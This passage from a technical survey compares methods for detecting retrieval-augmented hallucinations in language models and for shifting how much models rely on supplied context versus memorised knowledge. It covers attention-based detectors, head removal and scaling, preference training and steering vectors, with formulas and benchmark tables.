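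E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

A high score means that the token resembles the part of the passage that the head attends to.

For the parametric knowledge score, they apply the logit lens just before and just after a feed-forward layer and measure how much the predicted probabilities q have changed:

P = JSD(q before, q after)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If a layer moves "Paris" from 50% to 90% and "London" from 50% to 10%, P is about 0.10, and it is the same if the layer moves "London" to 90% instead. The score therefore measures how much a layer changes the prediction, not whether the change comes from memory. This is a weakness because feed-forward neurons can also favor the context, as the ones that IRCAN strengthens do.

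The detector combines the two scores, summed over selected layers and heads:

H = α ΣP − β ΣE

A higher H means a hallucination is more likely. Sun and colleagues chose the layers, heads and weights α and β separately for each model and dataset. One version for Llama-2-7B used just three heads and four feed-forward layers. They also built a faster version that works on chunks of text. It finds the passage chunk that gets the most attention from each answer chunk, then compares the two using a separate embedding model, which turns text into vectors.

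They tested both versions on RAGTruth, a set of answers, summaries and business descriptions in which people marked the hallucinations, and on Dolly, which also includes information extraction. The table compares the two versions' AUROC with the best result from other methods that read activations and from external checkers, most of which used GPT-4o-mini.

| Dataset and model | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks | Best other activation method | Best external checker |
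|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.716 | 0.729 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.786 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.679 | 0.711 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 | 0.707 |
| Dolly, Llama-3-8B | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.661 | 0.704 |

The chunk version outperformed the other methods in every row, but only by small margins on RAGTruth. Which of the two scores was more useful also varied. With the chunk version on RAGTruth and Llama-2-7B, the context score alone reached 0.710 and the knowledge score alone 0.618. On Dolly and Llama-3-8B, the context score alone reached 0.617 and the knowledge score alone 0.733, and adding the context score to the knowledge score barely improved the result.

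### The causal test and the correction method

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. This uniformity may come more from the responses than from the heads, because every head's score uses the same activation x. If truthful text is closer to the passage, nearly all the scores will rise together.

Sun and colleagues therefore intervened on the model, replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplying the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes altered the probability of truthful responses much more than the same changes to neighboring heads or layers did, so the selected components matter for writing truthful text. The test is weaker evidence about what causes hallucinations in normal use, because it used only truthful responses and a tenfold increase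 is an extreme change.

Their correction method, AARF (short for "Add Attention Reduce FFN"), computes H for each token during generation. When H exceeds a threshold, AARF strengthens the copying heads and weakens the selected feed-forward layers. The factors were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly. ParamMute keeps its layers muted for the whole answer, whereas AARF changes the model only at tokens where H exceeds the threshold. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare answers with and without the correction, and they conclude that it reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". The comparison covered only truthfulness, so it is unclear whether AARF has side effects like ParamMute's loss of math accuracy.

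### LEMON and models without labels

A detector that assigns a weight to each head has to be retrained for every new model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a restaurant that is closed on Mondays. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. The two models have the same number of layers and heads, but at the word "Sunday", the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions correlated at only 0.04. Across 104 hallucinated words that the models shared, the correlation never exceeded 0.19.

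LEMON is a neural network that treats the text as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as the links between them. Its best version applies the same small network to the values from every head in every layer and averages the results at the end, so the numbering of the heads doesn't affect its output. LEMON also receives the probability the language model gave to each token it wrote.

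Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained every detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, using the three RAGTruth tasks. For the "aligned" lookback ratios, they first matched heads in different models that had similar average ratios. The table gives the average AUROC over the three tasks.

| Model left out of training | Lookback ratios | Lookback ratios, aligned | Token probability | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
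| Llama-2-7B | 0.488 | 0.613 | 0.578 | 0.749 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.523 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.495 | 0.575 | 0.676 | 0.685 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.583 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.543 | 0.501 | 0.616 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.611 | 0.663 |
| Average | 0.515 | 0.571 | 0.598 | 0.694 |

Lookback ratios perform close to chance on a new model because the weights learned for one model's attention heads are of little use for another's. They work much better when trained on labeled answers from the new model. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues adapted LEMON to a new model with ten labeled examples, it beat lookback ratios trained on the same ten by 0.022. With more examples, the two performed comparably, so LEMON's main advantage is that it works before anyone has labeled the new model's answers.

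Attention supplies only part of LEMON's accuracy. A version that used only the sequence of token probabilities scored 0.645, and a version without the probabilities scored 0.656. LEMON scored 0.677 on ten sets of answers that models gave from memory, with no passage in the prompt, so it seems to detect general signs of error rather than departures from the context specifically.

LEMON scores text as the model writes it, so an application can stop an answer at the first suspicious point. On questions answered by Llama-2-13B, one setting cut short 27% of the answers but kept 90% of the text, and it reduced the rate of hallucinated content by more than 43%.

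### What attention to a passage leaves open

A model can attend to the right sentence and still misreport it. To see how often this happens, Sun and colleagues took responses in which Llama-2-7B had hallucinated and found the part of the passage the model attended to most while writing the unsupported phrase. GPT-4o judged that part sufficient to expose the error in 77.5% of cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that attention heads that suppress copying may be responsible, but they didn't test this.

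Strong attention to the context can even be a sign of hallucination. Some systems give the model a graph of linked facts instead of a passage. To detect hallucinations in these systems, *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) looks for attention that concentrates on the shortest path through the graph.

A detector can also make the opposite error and flag correct text because the model barely attended to the passage while writing that text. Suppose an answer correctly says that a shop opened in 1990 and closed in 2005, then adds that it was in business for 15 years. The model can get "15" from the dates it has just written, much as the models in Shan and colleagues' experiments took their totals from the lists they had written.

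Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, account for this indirect route. An open-weight model reads the finished answer twice, with and without the passage, and they subtract the two activations at each token:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with passage) − hᵢ(without passage)

They then subtract the part of this change that could have come through earlier answer tokens:

cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Δhⱼ

Here j runs over the earlier answer tokens and αᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j. A classifier receives both Δhᵢ and cᵢ. For "15" in the example, cᵢ should help the classifier detect that the passage influenced the token through the two dates. In tests with three open-weight models and two datasets, CORTEX located hallucinated tokens better than all five detectors it was compared with.

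In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that ReDeEP measures only two sources, the passage and the feed-forward layers. A large feed-forward contribution is normal for a word like "the" but suspicious for a name. They divide each token's probability among seven sources, including the question, the passage and the answer so far, then group the results by part of speech. Responses were more likely to contain hallucinations when the passage contributed little to the nouns.

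However, TPA divides each head's contribution among the parts of the text in proportion to attention, which doesn't show what the head writes from each part. It also gives every head in a layer a share with the same sign, so a head that suppresses a word counts as supporting it if the layer as a whole makes the word more likely.

Measures of similarity may give a faithful paraphrase a low score because it shares few words with the passage. They may also miss a false addition that closely resembles the passage. "Open every day" and "open every day except Monday" would probably have similar embeddings, although they contradict each other. A high external context score therefore can't rule out a small but important error.

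### Noisy labels

Detectors also learn from labels that are partly wrong. In the LEMON tests, people had labeled the RAGTruth answers from three models, and Qwen2.5-32B labeled those from the other three. Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked 90 of the machine-labeled answers, which contained 220 flagged phrases. Most flags were correct, but Qwen often flagged supported details in long, list-like answers. It marked "Cheese (optional)" as unsupported although the recipe included cheese, and "located in Santa Barbara, CA" although the business record named the city.

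If a detector correctly accepts these phrases, the test counts that as a mistake. A detector trained on such labels may also learn to flag faithful paraphrases. One of the datasets used for CORTEX has a different problem. It labels whole sentences, so if one date is wrong, every other word in the sentence also counts as a hallucination, including names the model copied correctly.

### Comparison with a separate checker

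A second language model can check the answer against the passage. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that tries to trace each claim in an answer back to the retrieved text. A reader can inspect the evidence for a claim, whereas an attention-based detector provides only a score. This approach also works on answers from closed models, whose attention weights are not available. CORTEX works on closed models too, but both methods require running a second model.

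Reading the internals of a model that is already running takes less computation than using a separate checker. LEMON added 6% to 8% to the generation time of Llama-2-13B. Most of the added time came from extracting the attention weights, which requires a slower way of computing attention, and from updating the graph. A checker needs at least one additional model run, and Lu and colleagues note that many methods need several calls or steps. Even so, in 2024 Chuang and colleagues paid only about $12 to have GPT-4o check 1,000 news summaries and $16 for 2,655 answers, or roughly 1.2 and 0.6 cents each.

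Accuracy depends on the checker. In the ReDeEP tests, where most checkers relied on GPT-4o-mini, the best checker beat every activation method except ReDeEP in three of the six cases, but it trailed ReDeEP's chunk version in all six. In Chuang and colleagues' tests, human reviewers agreed with the larger GPT-4o's verdict on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers. Those figures probably overstate how well it would do in practice, because GPT-4o had a reference answer to compare with and the reviewers saw its verdict before giving their own.

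Bar-Shalom and colleagues argue that separate checkers take too many resources for continuous monitoring, but they don't compare LEMON's accuracy with a checker's. The comparison would also need new labels for half of their models, because a checker produced the existing ones. An application could run a lightweight detector on every answer and send only the suspicious ones to a checker. If the detector flagged 20% of answers, this would avoid 80% of the checks, but the application would miss any errors in the answers that weren't flagged. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.69 could leave many such errors.

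## Changing attention heads to make models follow the context

Most detectors leave the model unchanged. Other methods change its attention heads so that it relies more on the text or, if the user prefers, more on its memory.

### PH3: removing the heads that favor the other source

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed groups of heads rather than scaling single ones as Yu and colleagues had. Their method, PH3, ranks every head by its effect on the answer and switches off those that make the model less likely to use the source the user wants.

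The prompts state, for example, that the capital of France is Rome and then ask for the capital. To measure how much one head supports "Rome", the researchers use path patching, a stricter form of activation patching:

1. They run the model on the prompt and save every head's output.
2. They replace "Rome" with a placeholder token, run the model again and save the outputs.
3. They run the original prompt once more, holding every head at its output from step 1 except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

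Because the other heads can't react to the change, the result reflects this head alone. Its context score is

S = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in step 1 − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in step 3

In a made-up example, the gap between the two probabilities is 0.20 in step 1. If the gap falls to 0.14 in step 3, the head's score is 0.06, which means it supports the context answer. If the gap rises to 0.25, the score is −0.05, and the head works against that answer. For the memory score, the placeholder replaces "France" instead, and Paris and Rome switch places in the formula.

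To make a model follow the text, Jin and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the heads with the lowest context scores. They used 200 examples to decide how many heads to remove. Removing 5% usually worked well, which is about 51 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows their results on capital cities, averaged over eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters.

| Method | Memory answers, when pushing toward memory | Context answers, when pushing toward the text |
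|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 20.8% | 85.3% |
| Context-aware decoding | not applicable | 77.7% |
| Removing heads ranked by gradients | 72.1% | 55.5% |
| PH3 | 93.7% | 88.8% |
| PH3 and an instruction | not tested | 98.4% |

An instruction to use the text did almost as well as PH3. PH3 has a clearer advantage in making models answer from memory, because telling these older models to ignore the text made them follow it more. The ranking method also matters, because gradients mix a head's own effect with the effects of other heads. Removing heads chosen by gradient barely raised the rate of answers from the context.

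Jin and colleagues found these heads using facts about capitals, then tried removing them for other kinds of fact. Removing the heads that oppose the memory answer raised GPT-2 XL's rate of memory answers from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% for the country a city is in. Removing heads to make OPT-1.3B follow the text about continents instead lowered its rate of context answers from 80.8% to 44.1%, and more than half of its replies gave neither the context answer nor the memory answer.

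The gains were smaller on ordinary questions with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. The paper's main reported improvement, 6.2 points averaged over three models, came from combining PH3 with an instruction. PH3 alone gained 4.8 points, and the instruction alone gained 2.4. Removing 5% of the heads worked less well on these questions than removing 3%.

### JuICE: running the model twice

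PH3 selects heads using one kind of prompt, a single false sentence. But Li and colleagues found that heads can change roles when the prompt changes, and that individually helpful interventions can work against each other when combined.

JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", accounts for heads' changing roles when it selects them. Li and colleagues take four examples and write each one without false text, with a false sentence and with a false passage. They scale each head up and down by several factors and record how the probability of the desired answer changes. They discard any head whose total effect is harmful for any of the three kinds of prompt, then rank the rest by their combined effect. This produces a list of heads to strengthen and a list of heads to weaken, each with five heads in small models and ten in models of about seven billion parameters or more.

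The second run deals with interventions that interfere with each other. In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and JuICE saves the selected heads' outputs, o₁. In the second run, each selected head computes a new output, o₂, and JuICE adds a scaled copy of the saved one:

o = o₂ + βo₁

The factor β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. Li and colleagues use a validation set to choose the positive value between 0 and 5 and the negative value between −3 and 0.

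Suppose an early head and a later head both support "London", and the later one adds 2.0 to London's logit. If the early head is off, the later head gets a different input and adds 1.0 to the logit of "Paris" instead. Switching off both heads loses that 1.0. With β = −1, JuICE also cancels the early head's output, because that head gets the same input in both runs. For the later head, it subtracts the saved 2.0 from London's logit and keeps the new 1.0 for Paris. The difference between Paris's logit and London's therefore shifts 3.0 further toward Paris than it would with both heads off.

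Li and colleagues tested this on six kinds of fact, with heads they had selected using only questions about capitals. The table shows how often Gemma-2b gave the correct memorized answer.

| Method | No false text | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to ignore the text | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| PH3, tuned on 200 examples | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
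| PH3, heads found with 4 examples | 63.5% | 25.7% | 0.1% |
| JuICE's heads, scaled in a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The last two rows use the same heads, so the second run accounts for about 21 of the points gained on false passages. PH3 also made Gemma worse at recalling facts when the prompt contained nothing misleading. For book authors, PH3 lowered Gemma's accuracy on these prompts from 73.0% to 33.3%, while JuICE raised it to 79.8%.

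In larger models, JuICE outperformed PH3 mainly after false passages. In LLaMA-2-7B, JuICE reached 82.5% and PH3 82.0% after a false sentence, but after a false passage JuICE reached 83.0% and PH3 54.5%. JuICE also worked with new wording. With prompts drawn at random from several templates, JuICE still got Gemma to give the memorized answer 64.5% of the time after a false sentence and 70.5% after a false passage.

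### JuICE in the direction of the context

The same method can push a model toward the text. Here Li and colleagues used NQ-Swap and four parts of MemoTrap, the set of sayings with unusual endings. These are Gemma-2b's rates of context answers:

| Method | NQ-Swap | Average of all five sets |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 38.7% | 45.0% |
| Context-aware decoding | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| PH3, tuned on 200 examples | 51.0% | 60.0% |
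| JuICE's heads, scaled in a single run | 38.7% | 52.4% |
| JuICE | 58.4% | 66.2% |

Much of the improvement in the average comes from proverb endings, where the rate rose from 26.5% to 74.6%. The researchers had selected the heads using examples from the same set. Without the proverbs, JuICE averages 64.1%, PH3 60.6% and context-aware decoding 54.6%, so JuICE's lead is smaller.

Of the five sets, NQ-Swap is the closest to a user asking about a document, and results there varied by model. JuICE scored much higher than context-aware decoding in LLaMA-2-7B (49.5% versus 29.8%) and about the same in Gemma-2b and LLaMA-3-8B. It scored much lower in OLMo-7B (27.4% versus 41.0%), Phi-2 (30.1% versus 41.1%) and StableLM-2 (13.0% versus 37.0%). Since context-aware decoding needs no search for heads, it may be the better choice for some models.

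Both methods run the model twice, which should roughly double the computation. JuICE also needs storage for the saved outputs, and Li and colleagues don't recommend it where efficiency is the main concern. They also note that their tests don't cover text that is only partly irrelevant, or questions where the answers from context and memory aren't clearly distinct.

### DySCO: rescaling attention during generation

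PH3 and JuICE change the output of selected heads. Another approach changes where heads attend, which matters most in long prompts. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a task in which a model follows a path through a long list of connections, looking up one connection at a time. As the list grew, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. Its query-focused retrieval heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5% at most steps, but the share of attention it received had fallen sharply.

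DySCO strengthens this signal in three steps each time the model generates a token:

1. It runs the model only up to the layers that contain the retrieval heads (layers 17 to 20 of 36 in Qwen3-8B) and averages the attention of these heads. It then blends the result with the scores from earlier steps, which get a weight of 0.4.
2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of this averaged attention, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
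3. It runs the whole model and multiplies the attention weights of the selected tokens by a factor β in every head, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

If the selected tokens receive 10% of a head's attention and β is 3, their share rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.90), or 25%. The selection changes as the model writes, so the next step of a calculation can draw on a different part of the text.

When prompts were 128,000 tokens long and the model wrote out its reasoning, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long texts. Its scores also rose by 3.5 points each on the book claims in CLIPPER and a test of finding one conversation among many similar ones. The next table compares versions of the method on Qwen3-8B, using LongBench v2 at 64,000 tokens and the path task at 16,000.

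| Version | LongBench v2 | Path task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 43.4 | 19 |
| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 |
| DySCO with random heads | 47.0 | 20 |
| DySCO with the selection fixed at the start | 47.5 | 23 |

On LongBench v2, random heads produced almost half of the gain, so part of the benefit there doesn't depend on finding the retrieval heads. On the path task, which requires a precise lookup at every step, random heads barely helped. On the same task at 32,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 1 to 2, though it raised the larger Qwen3-32B's from 21 to 33.

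The method had few side effects in these tests. Qwen3-32B lost one point on the shortest version of the path task, and Qwen3-8B did slightly worse on LongBench v2 when answering without reasoning. Speed is a bigger drawback. DySCO slows generation from 6.1 to 3.6 tokens per second, though it adds only a few percent to the total computation, because most of that goes into reading the long prompt. The current version also relies on a slow attention routine. Ye and colleagues estimate that ordinary decoding with a faster one would reach 17.8 tokens per second, about five times DySCO's speed.

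The DySCO paper didn't test prompts that contradict the model's memory, where more attention to the text might not always help. DySCO rescales every head, including any that suppress copying, and Ortu and colleagues' results suggest that strengthening those heads can favor the memorized answer. It isn't yet known whether the copying heads or the suppressing heads would have the larger effect under DySCO.

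### Training a model through its retrieval heads

Another approach is to train the model once instead of intervening on every answer. *From Interpretability to Performance* (January 2026) does this with RetMask, a method that uses a damaged copy of the model to create training data. RetMask finds the retrieval heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test and switches them off in the copy (40 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The intact model and the copy then answer the same set of about 294,000 requests, taken from real chatbot conversations.

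The damaged copy tends to lose track of details. Asked to write an introduction for a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, it called the company "Chengdu" and left out part of the street name. Training then teaches the model to prefer the intact model's reply, y⁺, to the damaged one, y⁻, by minimizing

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and β controls how far the two may differ. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the intact reply becomes more likely relative to the damaged one. This is direct preference optimization, a common training method that usually needs people or another model to judge which reply is better. RetMask needs no such judge because it treats every reply from the damaged copy as the worse one.

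The main test was HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks. The table gives average scores at 128,000 tokens after training with different kinds of rejected replies.

| Source of the rejected replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Retrieval heads off (RetMask) | 48.68 | 45.62 |
| Same number of other heads off | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Same number of random heads off | 47.04 | 45.86 |
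| A smaller model | 47.53 | 45.51 |

In Llama, RetMask gained 2.28 points and the alternatives gained 0.64 to 1.13, so between half and three-quarters of the improvement depends on retrieval heads. In Qwen, random heads did slightly better than RetMask at this length, though RetMask was ahead or level on shorter texts. A possible reason is that retrieval in Qwen is spread over more heads, so the heads left on can partly replace those turned off.

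Llama improved most on tasks that require pointing back to a source. Its score rose from 3.09 to 5.25 for writing answers with citations and from 13.73 to 18.16 for ranking passages by relevance. It gained only 1.1 points on questions with retrieved passages, where training against a smaller model gained twice as much. HELMET doesn't measure whether a model follows a text that contradicts its memory. *From Interpretability to Performance* cites a 2025 method by Lei Huang and colleagues that is more relevant to that question. It also switches off retrieval heads to create training data, and it aims to make long answers more faithful to the supplied text.

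The training had small effects on other abilities. Llama lost three points on a coding test and one each on math and general knowledge, but gained eight on difficult science questions. The largest loss among the four models tested was Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's four points on math. For Llama, finding the heads took up to two hours on one high-end processor, and generating the replies took 12 hours. The preference training took up to a day on four or eight processors. The trained model runs at its normal speed.

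### Adjusting attention by layer

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) study errors that occur even though the retrieved text contains the answer. They traced how information moved through Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 667 questions that each required several facts and came with both helpful and distracting passages. The question's tokens exchanged more information with one another in the first eight layers when the model answered correctly, whereas they connected sooner and more strongly to the passages when it answered wrongly. Guo and colleagues conclude that, in the wrong answers, the model was matching surface features of the text before it had fully processed the question.

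They therefore multiply attention weights by fixed factors during generation:

- Attention among the question's tokens gets a factor of 1.5 in the lower layers.
- Attention to the retrieved text gets a factor of 0.5 in the same layers.
- The connection from the question to the answer in progress gets a factor of 1.5 in the higher layers.

Accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. However, the researchers had used the same questions to diagnose the problem, so the gain may not carry over fully to new ones. They tested the three changes only together, didn't compare them with rescaling attention at random, and didn't measure the effect on other tasks.

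This method doesn't necessarily contradict DySCO, even though it reduces attention to the text and DySCO increases it. The reduction applies only to early layers and covers all the passages, helpful or not, while DySCO increases attention only to tokens that the retrieval heads have selected. Trying both on the same questions would show whether they can work together.

### Removing, scaling or training heads

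All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which rules out models that are available only through a company's interface. In other respects they differ considerably:

| Method | Preparation | Cost while running | Measured side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH3 (removes heads) | Rank all heads, tune on 200 examples | None | Worse recall in Gemma-2b without false text |
| JuICE (adds scaled outputs) | Four examples and a validation set | A second run | Almost none on recall without false text |
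| DySCO (scales attention) | Existing list of retrieval heads, two sets of parameters | Generation about 1.7 times slower | Small losses on a few tasks |
| Layer-wise attention | Mark the question, passages and answer | Small, according to Guo and colleagues | Not measured |
| RetMask (trains the model) | About 294,000 pairs of replies, up to a day of training | None | Losses of up to four points on math |

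Removing heads takes the least computation at run time but carries the greatest risk, because a head usually has more than one function. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how PH3 affects a model's other abilities. The risk is probably highest when PH3 is used to make a model ignore its text, since it then removes heads that read from the prompt. Wu and colleagues masked retrieval heads and found that written reasoning depends on such heads too.

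Scaling keeps the heads in place, and developers can turn it off for prompts that don't need it. For example, Ye and colleagues suggest using DySCO only for long inputs. Of these methods, only PH3 and JuICE have results for text that contradicts the model's memory, and those results don't include math or other reasoning tasks. RetMask has the broadest tests of general ability, but its changes are permanent, so developers who want the original behavior for some prompts have to keep a second copy of the model.

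## Steering vectors for context reliance

Changing attention heads requires finding the right ones first. A steering vector avoids that search by shifting the whole residual stream at one layer. Minder and colleagues trained their direction until it controlled the answer, but researchers can also compute a steering vector without training by subtracting one average activation from another.

### Subtracting one average from another

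To make a vector that favors the context, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?" and again on the question alone. In both runs, the researcher saves the activation h at the last token of the prompt, then repeats this for many other questions and averages the differences:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(text and question i) − h(question i)]

Averaging is meant to remove whatever is specific to one question. In a made-up example with two coordinates, adding the false text changes the activation by (4, 3) for France and by (4, −3) for Italy. The average is (4, 0), which keeps the change shared by both questions and cancels the change that depended on the city.

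The vector therefore can't supply the answer "London". It can only make the model more likely to take the answer from the text. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, argues that steering in general has this limit because a stored shift is a fixed average, whereas attention recomputes the effect of a text for every question. In tests, two Qwen models used a fact cleanly at most 15% of the time when it was stored as a shift, compared with 96% to 98% when it was in the prompt.

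The researcher then adds a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model answers a new question. The researcher chooses the layer, the token positions and the strength. If the activation is (1, 2) and the strength is 2, the example vector moves it to (9, 2).

### ContextFocus

In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) contrast two prompts. The first contains an instruction to answer from the provided context, followed by a false passage and a question. The second contains only the question. The researchers average over 1,501 examples from NQ-Swap and vary the instruction among 20 wordings so that the vector doesn't depend on one phrasing.

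They choose the layer by trying every layer on 200 other NQ-Swap questions. Layer 13 worked best in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 11 in Mistral-7B and layer 32 in Llama-3.1-70B. They add the vector at every position after the prompt, with a strength of 2. The table shows why they didn't use a higher strength, with results for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 questions from ConFiQA, the set with deliberately false passages.

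| Strength | Context answers | Memory answers | Replies with visible repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 57.3% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 5.0% | 52.9% |

At higher steering strengths, the model answers from memory even less often, but it stops producing usable text. At a strength of 3, one reply about a Harry Potter prophecy ended with the word "mother's" repeated over and over.

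To test which part of the contrast matters, Anand and colleagues also built one vector from the passage alone and one from the instruction alone. On NQ-Swap, the unmodified model gave the context answer 55.5% of the time. The passage vector raised this to 67.0%, the instruction vector to 64.0% and the full vector to 75.4%. They conclude that the two parts work best together. But the full vector is the sum of the other two, so it is probably longer than either. Unless the other two were scaled to the same length, part of the full vector's advantage could come from changing the model's activations more.

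### Steering compared with a better prompt

ConFiQA has three kinds of question. The first needs one fact, which the passage gets wrong. The other two need several facts, and the passage gets one of them wrong in the second kind and several wrong in the third. All the prompts already told the model to answer according to the context. Anand and colleagues also tried a prompt that attributes the passage to someone ("Bob said...") and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The table shows the percentage of answers that follow the context.

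| Model and questions | No intervention | "Bob" prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one fact | 35.3 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several facts, one false | 30.2 | 36.9 | 54.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several facts, several false | 12.5 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, one fact | 47.3 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, several facts, one false | 37.1 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 54.5 |
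| Llama-3.1-70B, several facts, several false | 28.8 | 50.6 | 40.9 | 53.4 |

On questions that need one fact, rewording the prompt worked about as well as steering, and combining the two worked better than either alone. On harder questions, steering the smaller Llama worked clearly better than rewording its prompt, and doing both worked worse than steering alone. In the 70-billion-parameter model, rewording the prompt worked better than steering. Anand and colleagues say that the two methods complement each other, which holds for the larger model but for only one of the three kinds of question in the smaller one.

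Llama-3.1-8B trained with ContextDPO, a preference-training method that used 13,500 examples, reached 81.1%, 59.8% and 59.1% on the three kinds of question when it was also given the "Bob" prompt. These scores are higher than those of ContextFocus with or without that prompt. Steering is quicker to set up, since making the vector took about 13 minutes on one A100 processor and training ContextDPO took 5.6 hours. Once the vector exists, generation runs at normal speed.

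Some of the measured gain comes from replies that the unmodified model arguably got right. Given a passage saying that France's official language is Irish, it replied that the language "is actually French, not Irish". With steering, it said Irish. The average reply shrank from 31 tokens to 16, partly, it seems, because the model stopped adding such corrections. Users do want the model to follow the passage when it is an accurate update. When a passage named Brian Niccol as the head of Starbucks, Llama-3.1-8B rejected it and named an earlier chief executive, and steering corrected the answer.

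### One direction with a signed strength

Lou and colleagues (October 2026) wanted a single vector that could push the answer toward either memory or the context. They contrast bare questions with the same questions after a false passage, and use no instruction. They subtract in the opposite order from ContextFocus, so a positive strength α should favor memory and a negative α should favor the context.

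They keep only questions that the model answers correctly in the original wording and in four paraphrases, and for which it switches to the false answer when the passage is added. The subtraction is therefore always between runs where the model is about to give the correct answer, such as "Paris", and runs where it is about to give the false one, such as "London".

Lou and colleagues choose the layer where the cosine between the two averages is lowest. They exclude the final layer if its activations mostly reflect the word the model is about to write. Suppose the averages are (4, 3) and (3, 4) at layer 5, and (4, 3) and (0, 5) at layer 10. The cosines are 0.96 and 0.60, so the method picks layer 10. The idea for this criterion came from Zhang and Lin's report that false text rotates the activation. The method selected layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and 21 in Qwen3-8B.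 When Lou and colleagues tested every layer, steering generally worked best at those with low cosines.

They edit only at the last token of the prompt and choose α on validation questions. Moving the edit from after the layer's feed-forward part to before it raised Mistral's rate of context answers from 60.2% to 71.1%, but it cut Gemma's rate of memory answers from 80.9% to 33.8%, about the same as without steering.

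As the steering strength α changes, replies often pass through a stage where they mention both answers. When asked how many episodes the fourth season of *The Flash* has, Llama first said 23, then that the answer "should be 23, not 360", and finally 360. Some answers stayed the same at every strength tested, such as "Africa" for a prompt that placed Antarctica's George V Coast there.

### How it compares with other methods

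Lou and colleagues compared their direction with most of the methods described so far and with three others. CSKS steers a large model with the help of small proxy models, CK-PLUG adjusts token probabilities during decoding, and SpARE edits sparse autoencoder features. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NQ-Swap:

| Method | Memory answers, steering toward memory | Context answers, steering toward the context |
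|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 33.7% | 49.4% |
| PH3 | 48.3% | 52.4% |
| Minder and colleagues' direction | 53.5% | 52.3% |
| JuICE | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| CK-PLUG | 54.5% | 53.4% |
| SpARE | 58.7% | 52.7% |
| CSKS | 52.4% | 57.2% |
| ContextFocus | 44.6% | 56.8% |
| Lou and colleagues' direction | 56.8% | 55.5% |

Steering toward memory raised memory answers by 23.1 points, while steering toward the context raised context answers by only 6.1. The paper bolds the 55.5% as the best result in its column, but CSKS and ContextFocus both scored higher. Context answers rose more in the other three models, for instance from 36.7% to 56.0% in Qwen3-8B. A vector made from a random split of the activations had almost no effect in any of the four models.

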